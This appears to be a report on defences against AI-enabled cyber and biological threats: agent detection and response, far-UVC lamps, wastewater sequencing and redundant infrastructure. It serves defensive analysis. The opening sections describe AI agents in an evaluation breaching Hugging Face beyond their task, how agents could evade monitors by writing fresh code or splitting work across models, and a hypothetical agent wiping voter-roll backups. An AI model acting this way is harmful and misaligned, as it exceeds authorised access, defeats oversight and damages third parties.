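Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could create a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the network would survive or escape law enforcement. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, adds that Anthropic's most capable models need specialised machines that exist essentially only in data centres, so the models couldn't copy themselves and run elsewhere.

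Much of the evidence from July supports these specialists. Separate credentials for each test machine, a prompt Linux update and fewer exposed passwords would all have made the agents' work harder. OpenAI writes that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But the agents found several flaws in Artifactory for which no fix was yet available, and they attacked Hugging Face while still running on OpenAI's hardware. Tait's argument is about an AI that escapes, so it offers little reassurance to victims of an agent still running in a data centre. Established practice also protects only organisations that follow it, and many would have to patch far faster than the 87-day median to do so.

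### Detection and response

Detection can limit an intrusion that hardening failed to prevent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 two AI models completed simulated 32-step intrusions without human help, though only on small, weakly defended networks. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder would finish 19 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 10 percent would cut this to 3 percent. This works even if the intruder doesn't fear detection, but somebody has to stop it before it reaches the next step.

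Agents may be harder to detect than conventional malware, which investigators can often recognise by its code. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to write new code as they go, vary their methods and blend in with the legitimate AI tools on a network. An attacker could also split the work among several companies' models, so that no company sees enough of it to raise an alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that AI and cloud companies share warnings through an exchange.

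They also recommend honeypots, which are decoy systems that no honest user has a reason to enter. A database of fake passwords can reveal even an agent whose code is entirely new. An agent might avoid anything that looks like a trap, but it could then also pass over some real targets.

AI can help sort the resulting alerts, as it did for Hugging Face, but the defending AI may itself be untrustworthy. Even a correct alert achieves little if staff let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

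OpenAI has therefore also changed how it responds to alerts. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and someone is called at any hour for the most severe alerts. The responding teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. A small hospital with no security staff at night would need something similar, but an automatic shutdown there could disconnect equipment that patients depend on.

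## Far-UVC light and metagenomic surveillance

Protecting people from disease is harder than protecting computers from a software flaw. A single patch can protect every computer that installs it, but most vaccines and drugs work against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and developing a new vaccine or drug usually takes months or years. An attacker needs only one of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a RAND report on this imbalance.

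Far-UVC light and metagenomic surveillance avoid much of this problem. Far-UVC damages proteins and genetic material, which all viruses and bacteria contain. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. Both work the same way whether a terrorist, a rogue AI or an infected animal started the outbreak.

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) points out that air disinfection can also run before anyone notices an outbreak. This matters most for diseases that people spread before they feel ill. Unlike a stockpile of a particular vaccine, air disinfection doesn't show attackers which pathogens a government fears most.

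### How far-UVC inactivates microbes

Most far-UVC lamps contain krypton and chlorine. An electric discharge makes the two gases form short-lived molecules, which emit ultraviolet light at 222 nanometres as they break apart. The lamps also emit a little light at longer wavelengths, which can harm people, so manufacturers add a filter that removes most of it.

Older germicidal lamps use mercury and emit light at 254 nanometres, which directly damages microbes' genetic material but can also burn skin and eyes. Installers therefore aim these lamps across the room above people's heads, or enclose them in a duct or cabinet.

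Far-UVC seems to damage viruses in a different way. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) describe evidence that a virus's proteins absorb most of the light's energy. The proteins may then pass energy to the genetic material beside them, or bind to it, so that the virus can no longer infect a cell. The details need more research.

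Strong absorption by biological material also protects people. According to *Far-UVC light* (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018), the light can't get through even the outer, non-living layers of the skin and eye. It reaches all the way into viruses and bacteria because they are about a micrometre across or smaller.

The damage depends on the dose, which is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time. Far-UVC works on very different viruses, but some need a much larger dose than others. In a small laboratory chamber, inactivating 90 percent of an airborne virus took 0.11 millijoules per square centimetre for an influenza virus, 0.19 for a human coronavirus and 0.98 for a mouse norovirus. At 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre, the intensity that the stricter of two common safety guidelines allows for eight hours, these doses would take about 2, 4 and 20 minutes.

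### Equivalent air changes per hour

Engineers compare ways of cleaning air by how much ventilation would have the same effect. One air change is a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room. Lamps provide 10 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) if they reduce the concentration of infectious microbes as much as 10 extra air changes an hour would.

Suppose a room already has A air changes an hour, somebody releases microbes into it at a steady rate, and lamps reduce the concentration to a fraction f of what it was. If the air is well mixed, the lamps provide

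E = A × (1/f − 1)

equivalent air changes per hour. With three air changes an hour, lamps that leave 8 percent of the microbes infectious provide 3 × (1/0.08 − 1), or about 35 eACH.

A percentage alone can mislead because it depends on ventilation. In a room with nine air changes an hour, the same lamps would leave 9 ÷ (9 + 35), or 20 percent, of the microbes infectious. The lamps would clean the air just as fast, but ventilation would already be removing more of the microbes.

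### Tests in a chamber and an occupied room

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) reported the first test of far-UVC on airborne microbes in a room-sized space in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*. They mounted five lamps on the ceiling of an empty 32-cubic-metre chamber at the University of Leeds, ventilated it with three air changes an hour, and continuously released *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium, into it.

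At the highest intensity, the five lamps reduced the concentration of live bacteria by 98.4 percent, the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour (eACH). At an intensity close to the stricter safety limit, the reduction was 92 percent, or 35 eACH. At a tenth of that intensity, it was 29 percent. Eadie and colleagues calculated that a typical portable air cleaner would provide about 6 to 16 eACH in the same chamber.

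The bacterium was less sensitive to far-UVC than influenza and coronaviruses were in laboratory tests, so the lamps might work better against those viruses. But the chamber's air was well mixed, so the lamps may work less well in a larger room with stagnant corners.

Tests in occupied rooms are harder, because researchers can't easily release microbes around people, and natural levels of a virus change from day to day. Buonanno and colleagues avoided both problems by using a room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. The used bedding releases large amounts of a mouse norovirus that doesn't harm people. Over four months, they ran four ceiling lamps in alternate weeks while the staff worked as usual. Air samples contained 99.8 percent less infectious virus when the lamps were on (95 percent confidence interval 98.2 to 99.9 percent).

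This result is difficult to convert into air changes. The formula gives 14,800 eACH, but a standard correction for the room's poor air mixing reduces the figure to between 1,480 and 2,960. Even the lower number doesn't fit the laboratory results. By those results, reaching it would have required an average intensity of about 170 microwatts per square centimetre, far above anything the researchers measured in the room. They suggest that tumbling air or differences in the droplets may have made the virus more vulnerable than in the laboratory.

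Nobody has explained this gap, and the Leeds results show a similar one. *Large-Scale Chamber Tests of In-Room Germicidal Ultraviolet (GUV) Systems* (Blatchley, Belenky and Claus, 2026) reviews best practices for such tests, which may help. Until the gap is explained, a cautious planner could rely on the laboratory figures. At 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre, they imply about 7 eACH for the mouse norovirus, 36 for the coronavirus and 58 for the influenza virus. The coronavirus and influenza figures are still well above the 12 air changes per hour that Lerner and colleagues give as standard for mechanical ventilation in high-risk hospital areas.

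### From cleaner air to lower risk

The Wells–Riley formula estimates how much cleaner air reduces the risk of infection:

P = 1 − exp(−I × q × b × t ÷ Q)

P is the chance that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected. I is the number of infected people there, q is the number of infectious doses each releases per hour, b is a person's breathing rate in cubic metres per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the supply of clean air in cubic metres per hour. An infectious dose is the amount that would infect about 63 percent of the people who inhaled it.

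Suppose one infected person, who releases 10 doses an hour, spends two hours in a 100-cubic-metre room with other people. Each of the others breathes 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour, and ventilation supplies 100 cubic metres an hour, or one air change. The exponent is 1 × 10 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.1, so each of them has a 9.5 percent risk of infection. Lamps that provide 20 eACH have the same effect as an extra 2,000 cubic metres of clean air an hour. That raises the total to 2,100 cubic metres an hour and cuts the risk to about 0.5 percent.

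The table repeats the calculation for a pathogen that infected people release at ten times the rate.

| Clean air supply | Risk at 10 doses an hour | Risk at 100 doses an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One air change | 9.5% | 63% |
| One air change plus 5 eACH | 1.7% | 15% |
| One air change plus 20 eACH | 0.5% | 4.7% |

With the more infectious pathogen, 20 eACH still leaves about half the risk that the less infectious one poses without lamps. Lerner and colleagues cite a model of measles in schools in which older methods similarly fell short. Better filters, much more ventilation and large air cleaners together would still leave unvaccinated pupils with 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in ordinary classrooms.

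Small risks also add up over repeated exposures. Someone who sat through 100 of these meetings, each with one person infected with the milder pathogen, would have a 38 percent chance of catching it even with the lamps. Without the lamps, infection would be almost certain.

The formula assumes that infectious particles spread evenly through the room, so it is of little use for two people talking face to face. If breath takes five seconds to travel from one person to the other, far-UVC at 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre would inactivate only about 8 percent of the influenza virus on the way. The lamps therefore mainly protect against virus that builds up in shared air.

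### Whether fewer people fall ill

Trials of older ultraviolet lamps suggest that cleaner air can prevent infections. In one hospital experiment that Eadie and colleagues cite, guinea pigs breathed air from a ward of tuberculosis patients. Ultraviolet lamps in the upper part of the rooms reduced the share of animals infected from 35 to 9.5 percent. In the 1940s, such lamps appeared to reduce measles in schools, but later studies did not repeat the result. According to Lerner and colleagues, researchers have since attributed this to children infecting one another in places without lamps, such as school buses.

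*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass et al., 2025) reports a much smaller benefit from a randomised trial in four Australian care homes. The researchers installed conventional ultraviolet devices in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, and alternated periods with them on and off over two years. Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the devices on, but the confidence interval ran from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. An analysis of weekly trends found a statistically significant reduction of 12 percent, but the researchers added that analysis after COVID-19 forced them to extend the trial.

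The devices weren't in residents' bedrooms, which might explain the small effect. If lamps prevented 95 percent of infections in communal areas, but only a tenth of all infections happened there, the total would fall by 9.5 percent. The trial can't show whether the effect was small for this reason or because the devices cleaned the air too slowly.

The first results for far-UVC in care homes look much better, but they are hard to believe as they stand. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes for six months. Ten homes continued as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had lamps in both its common rooms and bedrooms.

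The home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment, after adjustment for age. The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31 percent fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. More light should have produced a larger reduction. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from bacteria that residents already carry, and the first home cleaned its common rooms every day, which most of the others did not. Kristensen and colleagues, whose affiliations include the lamps' maker, UV Medico, call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

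*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, a protocol by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes a trial under way in care homes that randomises facilities to test whether far-UVC devices reduce respiratory infections. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial of 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. All the devices are switched on, but some have a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so staff and residents can't tell which ones work. The last test period was due to end in April 2026.

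Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), an article from the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, argues that no company can afford the trials that cautious institutions expect. Blueprint has since awarded about $1 million for research on how well far-UVC works in real conditions, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). This is a small amount for a technology that might one day be installed in millions of rooms.

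### Exposure limits, ozone and cost

The two common safety guidelines for far-UVC exposure differ widely. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection recommends a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours, an average of 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists allows 160 millijoules for the eyes and about 480 for the skin, or averages of 5.5 and 16.6 microwatts. Both limits apply to the dose a person receives, so the light directly under a lamp can exceed these averages if nobody stays there for long.

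Studies so far have found little harm from far-UVC light, but few lasted long. Lerner and colleagues describe one in which hairless mice received 400 millijoules a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks without developing the DNA damage that usually precedes skin cancer. Another mouse experiment, however, found minor skin damage at much lower doses. The only long-term study of people followed six eye doctors for a year, and they spent less than seven hours a week under the lamps.

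Cells without a protective outer layer are more vulnerable. *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* reports signs of broken DNA at doses from 5 to 50 millijoules. Ceiling lamps don't expose the lungs to light, so this result matters more for proposals to treat airway infections with light. Görlitz, Justen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far‐UVC technologies*, call for long trials at high doses. Such trials would be especially useful for pandemic planning, because the most infectious pathogens would require the brightest light.

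Far-UVC also produces ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with chemicals such as those in cleaning products to form fine particles. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. Four powerful lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion. A single lamp of the size its maker recommends for such a room made no significant difference.

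Even the single lamp may have produced a little ozone. The room averaged 3.4 parts per billion less ozone than the lounge next door with the lamp off, but only 0.6 less with it on. Changes in outdoor ozone levels could explain some of that difference. The researchers recommend using the weakest light that disinfects the room, together with better ventilation.

Cost is probably a bigger obstacle to using far-UVC everywhere. Lerner and colleagues cite an estimate of $10,000 to $20,000 a year to treat 1,000 square feet (93 square metres). At that price, treating a 10,000-square-metre office building would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million a year. A conventional upper-room fixture costs $900 to $1,600 to buy, and bulk purchases bring its total cost to about $300 a year.

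Lerner and colleagues therefore recommend using upper-room lamps and portable air cleaners for now where people regularly spend much of their day. A Founders Pledge report, summarised in *Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, similarly suggests supporting germicidal light without committing to one wavelength. But upper-room lamps need ceilings above about 2.4 metres and enough air movement to carry microbes up to the light. Far-UVC also works in rooms with lower ceilings and at the height where people breathe.

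### Rooms without lamps

Far-UVC lamps clean the air only in the rooms where they are installed. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and the lamps prevent 95 percent of infections in those rooms. The outbreak shrinks only if each person infects fewer than one other on average, so more than about 70 percent of infections would have to be ones that would otherwise happen in rooms with lamps. If each person would normally infect only 1.5 others, the threshold would be about 35 percent.

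Far-UVC lamps in offices, schools and hospitals might therefore stop a moderately infectious disease, but would probably only slow a very infectious one, because people also infect one another at home. Slowing it would still leave more time to respond. If each round of infections takes five days to lead to the next, an outbreak in which each person infects three others grows about 470-fold in four weeks, but only about 10-fold if lamps halve the number infected by each person to 1.5.

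The lamps also have to stay on. Researchers in the Danish trial found that somebody had unplugged a few of them. Lerner and colleagues warn that people who don't trust the technology might avoid the rooms or damage the lamps, and that interest in maintaining them may fade when there is no outbreak.

### From a sewage sample to an alarm

Metagenomic surveillance can reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise it, but it doesn't stop anyone from catching the disease. Surveillance often starts with sewage, because one sample can represent everyone whose toilets drain to the same treatment plant. *Revealing the hidden burden* explains that sewage contains genetic material from faeces, urine and saliva, including from people who never see a doctor.

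A laboratory concentrates the viruses and extracts the genetic material. A sequencing machine then reads millions or billions of short fragments, and software compares these "reads" with databases of known organisms. If reads match a dangerous pathogen, analysts check for contamination and sequence another sample before they alert health officials.

Most wastewater programs use a cheaper method, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies and detects a chosen stretch of genetic material. PCR is very sensitive, but its users have to know what to look for. With metagenomics, software can flag reads that only partly resemble a known virus, or an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common every week, as it would during an epidemic.

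This breadth reduces sensitivity, because nearly all the reads come from harmless organisms. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that sequencing everything in wastewater was not sensitive enough to track the genetics of human viruses. Results improved when the researchers used molecular probes to capture respiratory viruses before sequencing. The probes covered many viruses at once, but using them again requires some knowledge of what to look for.

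### How many people are infected before an alarm

The more a laboratory sequences, the fewer people must be infected before it can raise an alarm. Suppose one read in 10 million comes from the pathogen when 1 percent of a city's people are infected, and analysts want 100 such reads to raise an alarm. A laboratory that produces a billion reads a week would reach that number when 1 percent of people are infected. One that produces 10 billion would reach it at 0.1 percent, or 1,000 people in a city of a million.

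Processing time also increases the number of people infected before the alarm. If infections double every week and the result takes a week, that number doubles. These figures are illustrative, because the true share of reads that come from the pathogen varies greatly with the pathogen and how the laboratory prepares the sample. Even for PCR, *Monitoring an Emergent Pathogen at Low Incidence in Wastewater Using qPCR*, a study of mpox in Switzerland, describes sensitivity at low infection levels as an outstanding question.

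A 2022 polio outbreak in New York shows how far a disease can spread unnoticed. Doctors discovered the outbreak when it paralysed a young adult. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* uses the published estimate that this type of poliovirus paralyses about one in 2,000 unvaccinated people it infects. One case of paralysis therefore suggests roughly 2,000 infections. If all of those infected lived in the patient's home county, Rockland, about 0.6 percent of its 340,000 or so residents had caught the virus before anyone noticed.

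The estimate is very uncertain because the first paralysis could come early or late by chance. If each infection has a one in 2,000 chance of causing paralysis, there is a 90 percent chance that the first paralysis comes between about the 100th and the 6,000th infection, or between 0.03 and 1.8 percent of the county. Infections among vaccinated people would add to the total.

Wastewater sampling could have given an earlier warning. *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* describes 295 days of sampling on a large university campus and in the surrounding county. The sampling detected new coronavirus variants up to 14 days before tests on patients did. If an outbreak doubles every week, a quarter as many people are infected 14 days earlier, which would reduce the Rockland figure from 0.6 to about 0.15 percent. If it doubles twice a week, the figure would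 be about 0.04 percent.

The 14-day warning was the best result, and the researchers were looking for variants of a virus they already knew. An untargeted search for a new pathogen would probably give less warning, unless the laboratory sequenced much more. If the pathogen made most infected people obviously ill within days, doctors might notice it first.

### Existing programs

Health agencies already collect sewage widely, but mostly test it for pathogens they have chosen in advance. Polio programs have tested sewage this way since the 1960s, according to *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater*. In 2023, the US National Wastewater Surveillance System covered about 40 percent of the population, mainly with PCR tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. Roughly a fifth of American homes use septic tanks instead of sewers, so sampling at treatment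 plants can't reach everyone.

Untargeted sequencing covers far fewer people. SecureBio, a US nonprofit, runs a network that sequences sewage from several American cities. A British hospital program sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory infections, and in December 2024 the government announced plans to extend it to as many as 30 sites. Patients reach the hospital after the first traces of a pathogen appear in sewage, but a sample from a patient's lungs contains far more of the pathogen, so a laboratory needs much less sequencing to find it.

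Harvard's Belfer Center wants the United States to build a permanent national monitoring system for known and new biological threats. It stresses steady funding as well as laboratories. Steady funding is sensible because a program that closes between pandemics would miss the start of the next one.

Partial coverage still helps, because an outbreak that begins in a town without sampling will usually reach a monitored city if it keeps growing. By then, however, it may be several doublings larger. Airports and large transport hubs are useful places to sample because travellers bring in infections from places without surveillance.

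### After the alarm

Surveillance protects people only if individuals and institutions respond to it. Suppose an alarm comes when 1,000 people are infected, and infections double every week. If officials act after two weeks, 4,000 people will be infected, and if they act after eight weeks, 256,000 will be. A system 16 times as sensitive would raise the alarm four weeks earlier, but a four-week delay in responding would cancel that benefit.

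Officials have reason to hesitate, because most alarms about rare events are false. If 200 sites each send a sample every week, and one sample in 1,000 causes a false alarm, there will be about 10 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new outbreak occurs once a decade, only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Closing schools after every alarm would be unreasonable, so officials need a quick way to check, such as a second sample and a test that local hospitals can use within days.

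Health officials can't shut down a city as easily as OpenAI's staff can pause an AI agent, but they could agree in advance which evidence would trigger which measures. They could begin with measures that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as warning hospitals and giving their staff masks.

Responding to a detected pathogen is easiest when tests and vaccines already exist. According to the Swiss mpox study, finding poliovirus in sewage in Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States prompted public health action. All three countries had a polio vaccine available. For a new pathogen, health services would first have to develop tests and vaccines. The Belfer Center warns that public health systems often identify threats only after they have begun to spread, and sees wastewater monitoring and metagenomic sequencing as ways to shorten the time between a suspicious signal and a coordinated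 response.

Far-UVC and surveillance make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Lamps work before surveillance raises an alarm and while people debate what the alarm means. Building owners can use an alarm to decide when to turn on equipment that is too costly or too bright to run every day, as long as they have already installed it.

### Comparison with RAND's layered approach

RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends better biosurveillance and "bioattribution", or tracing a pathogen to whoever made or released it. It also recommends filters on AI tools that design biological molecules, stronger enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment, and checks before companies synthesise DNA.

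Most of these measures are meant to stop an attacker before a release, whereas far-UVC and metagenomic surveillance limit the damage afterward, even if the attacker has found an unfiltered tool or an unchecked supplier.

Another RAND project looked for mitigations across the whole chain of risk. Its report, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), describes a workshop with 22 specialists in Washington in January. Small teams worked on AI models, supply chains and gaps in governance, and had to identify how their own proposals might fail. The same exercise would suit far-UVC and surveillance, since both depend on institutions that may lose interest. RAND has also studied protection against the pathogen itself. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) reviews possible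 preparations for especially challenging biological threats.

A RAND report from August 2026 sets out nine measures and treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) links deterrence to resilience in its title. This is deterrence by denial, so a government has to publicize its defenses if it wants them to deter attacks, although they provide protection even without publicity.

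Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that the threat requires a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". If controls on tools and materials stopped 90 percent of attempts, and lamps, surveillance and a fast response together prevented 80 percent of the harm from the rest, 2 percent of the original harm would remain. If a capable AI got past all the controls, the other defenses would still prevent 80 percent of the harm, as long as they covered the route it chose.

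## Redundant infrastructure

Redundancy limits the damage from an attack that has already succeeded. A hospital with its own generator still has electricity when attackers cut the power. The harm from an outage is roughly the loss per day multiplied by the number of days it lasts. Backups can reduce the daily loss by keeping essential services running, or reduce the number of days by shortening the repair.

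### How much time backups buy

Spare equipment shortens repairs. Replacing a small control device might take hours with a spare on the shelf, but weeks if the company has to order one. A large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) advises utilities to work out how many spares they need and consider borrowing from one another. Borrowing is cheaper than buying, but it fails if the lenders need the same parts. If ten companies share 20 spare devices, they can re-equip one company that loses 20, but not three that each lose 20 on the same day.

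An offline backup is a copy of data or software that is not connected to any network, so an intruder can't delete it remotely. A nightly copy limits the loss to about a day's data. Restoring 100 terabytes at one gigabyte a second still takes about 28 hours. The copy should be older than the break-in. In Ukraine, intruders had access for more than six months before they cut the power, so a company that kept only 30 days of backups could have restored their malware along with its own files.

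Staff can run equipment by hand while engineers rebuild the computers that normally control it. This can give the engineers weeks or months, as long as enough trained people are available to cover every shift.

Engineers can also split a power grid into islands, sections that run separately. Each island has to generate enough power to meet its own demand. If an island can generate 80 megawatts and its customers want 100, the operator has to disconnect a fifth of the demand, perhaps by cutting off each of five districts in turn. The island can run like this for as long as its power stations have fuel, but it can't draw power from its neighbours if a station breaks down.

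A town with 14 days of stored food can get through a 20-day supply interruption if everyone eats 30 percent less. Medicine is harder to ration, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely cut their insulin by the same amount. Insulin also needs refrigeration, so a long power cut can spoil the stock.

### Independent and common-cause failures

Suppose a hospital has three backup power supplies, and each has a 0.1 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001.

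Suppose a tenth of each supply's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as contaminated fuel. This shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each supply also has a 0.09 chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance of losing all three is then about 0.01 + 0.09³, or 0.011, roughly ten times higher than if the failures were independent. When a shared weakness disables several backups at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

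For n backups, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that one backup fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause. The table uses p = 0.1.

| Number of backups | No shared causes | A tenth of failures shared | A twentieth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0051 |

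When a tenth of failures have a shared cause, adding a fourth backup barely reduces the risk of total failure. Halving that share, for example by buying fuel from different suppliers, nearly halves the risk.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A backup computer offered no protection if it received the same update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't download a repair, so staff had to fix them one at a time. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British nonprofit that estimates the cost of cyber incidents, notes that the failure disrupted thousands of firms at once.

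### How attackers exploit shared weaknesses

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but a deliberate attacker looks for a shared weakness. If one administrator password controls all three of the hospital's power supplies, and an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing it, the chance of losing all three is at least 50%, a risk that records of past accidents would not show.

On 29 December 2025, attackers sabotaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by the country's national computer emergency team, describes several weaknesses that the farms shared. Every farm used the same brand of device for remote access and exposed it to the internet, and the device's accounts required only a password. Much of the equipment behind these devices still had its default password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords, so one stolen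 password may have given the attackers access to several farms.

The farms kept generating electricity because the damaged controllers handled communication and remote control. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Some farms had given their control computers a different administrator password, and the attackers failed to get into those machines.

The sabotage was apparently at least partly automated, and not very flexible. It worked through each site's devices in order of network address, and if it failed on one, it skipped the rest in that part of the network. A capable AI agent would probably have tried the remaining devices.

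CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a simultaneous attack on a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but the operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The attackers got in through a private mobile network in which any connected device could reach any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad, so the same method might work against many other plants.

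An AI could also plan around a backup. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that breaks into a country's electoral commission and reads that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote. The agent wipes the servers and their backups the day before the printing, so the commission has no paper copy to use instead.

### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian power companies and disconnected at least 27 substations. The three attacks came within 30 minutes of one another and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

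The attackers also tried to delay the recovery. They wiped computers and scheduled the backup power for the companies' servers to switch off, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, a step SANS and E-ISAC call "blowing the bridges", so operators could not have reconnected those substations remotely even with working computers.

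Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers (large switches) by hand. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university teaching notes, the outage lasted one to six hours, and restoring the computer systems took months of work afterward. If every customer had lost power for six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. If the companies had needed a week to restore remote control first, it would have been about 38 million.

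Manual operation worked because a person could close a breaker without the equipment the attackers had damaged. Staff also have to stop the computers from opening the breakers again. CISA therefore advises companies to plan for a control system that actively disrupts safe operation.

### Jaguar Land Rover and two cases from 2026

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover apparently had no comparable way to keep working. After an attack in late August 2025, it shut down its computer systems and stopped production for about five weeks. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that plants in Britain, Slovakia, Brazil, China and India all stopped. Having factories in five countries did not protect the company, presumably because its plants depended on the same systems.

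The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated in October 2025 that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) would cost the British economy £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affect more than 5,000 organisations. Each week without production cost JLR's British manufacturing operations about £108 million. Many suppliers had trouble paying their bills, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support them, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*.

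A slow recovery can lose as much output as the shutdown. The estimate assumed that output would rise in a straight line from early October to early January, about 13 weeks. If output started near zero, the loss would equal about six and a half more weeks of full production. The estimate also assumed that JLR would then run at 120 percent of its usual output for three months, which would make up for only about two and a half weeks.

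Two smaller attacks in the summer of 2026 also differed in their effects. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reports that the township lost remote monitoring on 27 July, but water and sewer services continued. In August, an attack on the medical device maker Boston Scientific disrupted its orders and shipping worldwide. Employees at Irish plants were sent home or told not to come in, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations*.

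### Yearly costs and fading skills

Companies pay for redundancy every year, including the many years when nobody attacks them. Suppose JLR could have bought a fallback system that cut its five-week shutdown to one week. At a loss of £108 million a week, the system would have saved £432 million. If the chance of such an attack is 2 percent a year, the system is worth about £8.6 million a year to JLR.

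The system would be worth far more to the country as a whole, about £30 million a year if it also prevented four-fifths of the £1.9 billion national loss. At a cost of £20 million a year, it would therefore be a good investment for Britain but not for JLR. If AI raised the chance of an attack to 5 percent, the system would be worth £21.6 million a year to JLR, and the company would have reason to buy it.

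Dubber and Lazar note that many infrastructure operators lack manual fallbacks because of the cost or because they trust their outer defenses to keep intruders out. They recommend paper records, manual signalling and recovery plans that don't need a working network.

Manual operation also depends on people who know how to do it, and they lose the skill as automation takes over their work. An engineer who last closed a breaker by hand ten years ago will probably be slower and more likely to make a dangerous mistake. Automation also lets companies employ fewer engineers. If 27 substations each need an hour of work, including travel, nine crews can finish in three hours, but three crews need nine. Regular drills preserve the skill but take staff away from their normal work. The problem grows as companies hand more of this work to AI, especially if that AI could turn against them.

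### Attacks during recovery

An attacker can strike again before the victim has recovered. Suppose rebuilding a system takes r days of uninterrupted work, and any successful attack in that time forces staff to start again. If successful attacks come at random, at an average of λ a day, the expected time to finish is

(exp(λ × r) − 1) ÷ λ

The table compares a 10-day rebuild done in a single stage with one done in ten one-day stages. In the second case, staff secure each stage when they finish it, so a later attack destroys only the stage in progress.

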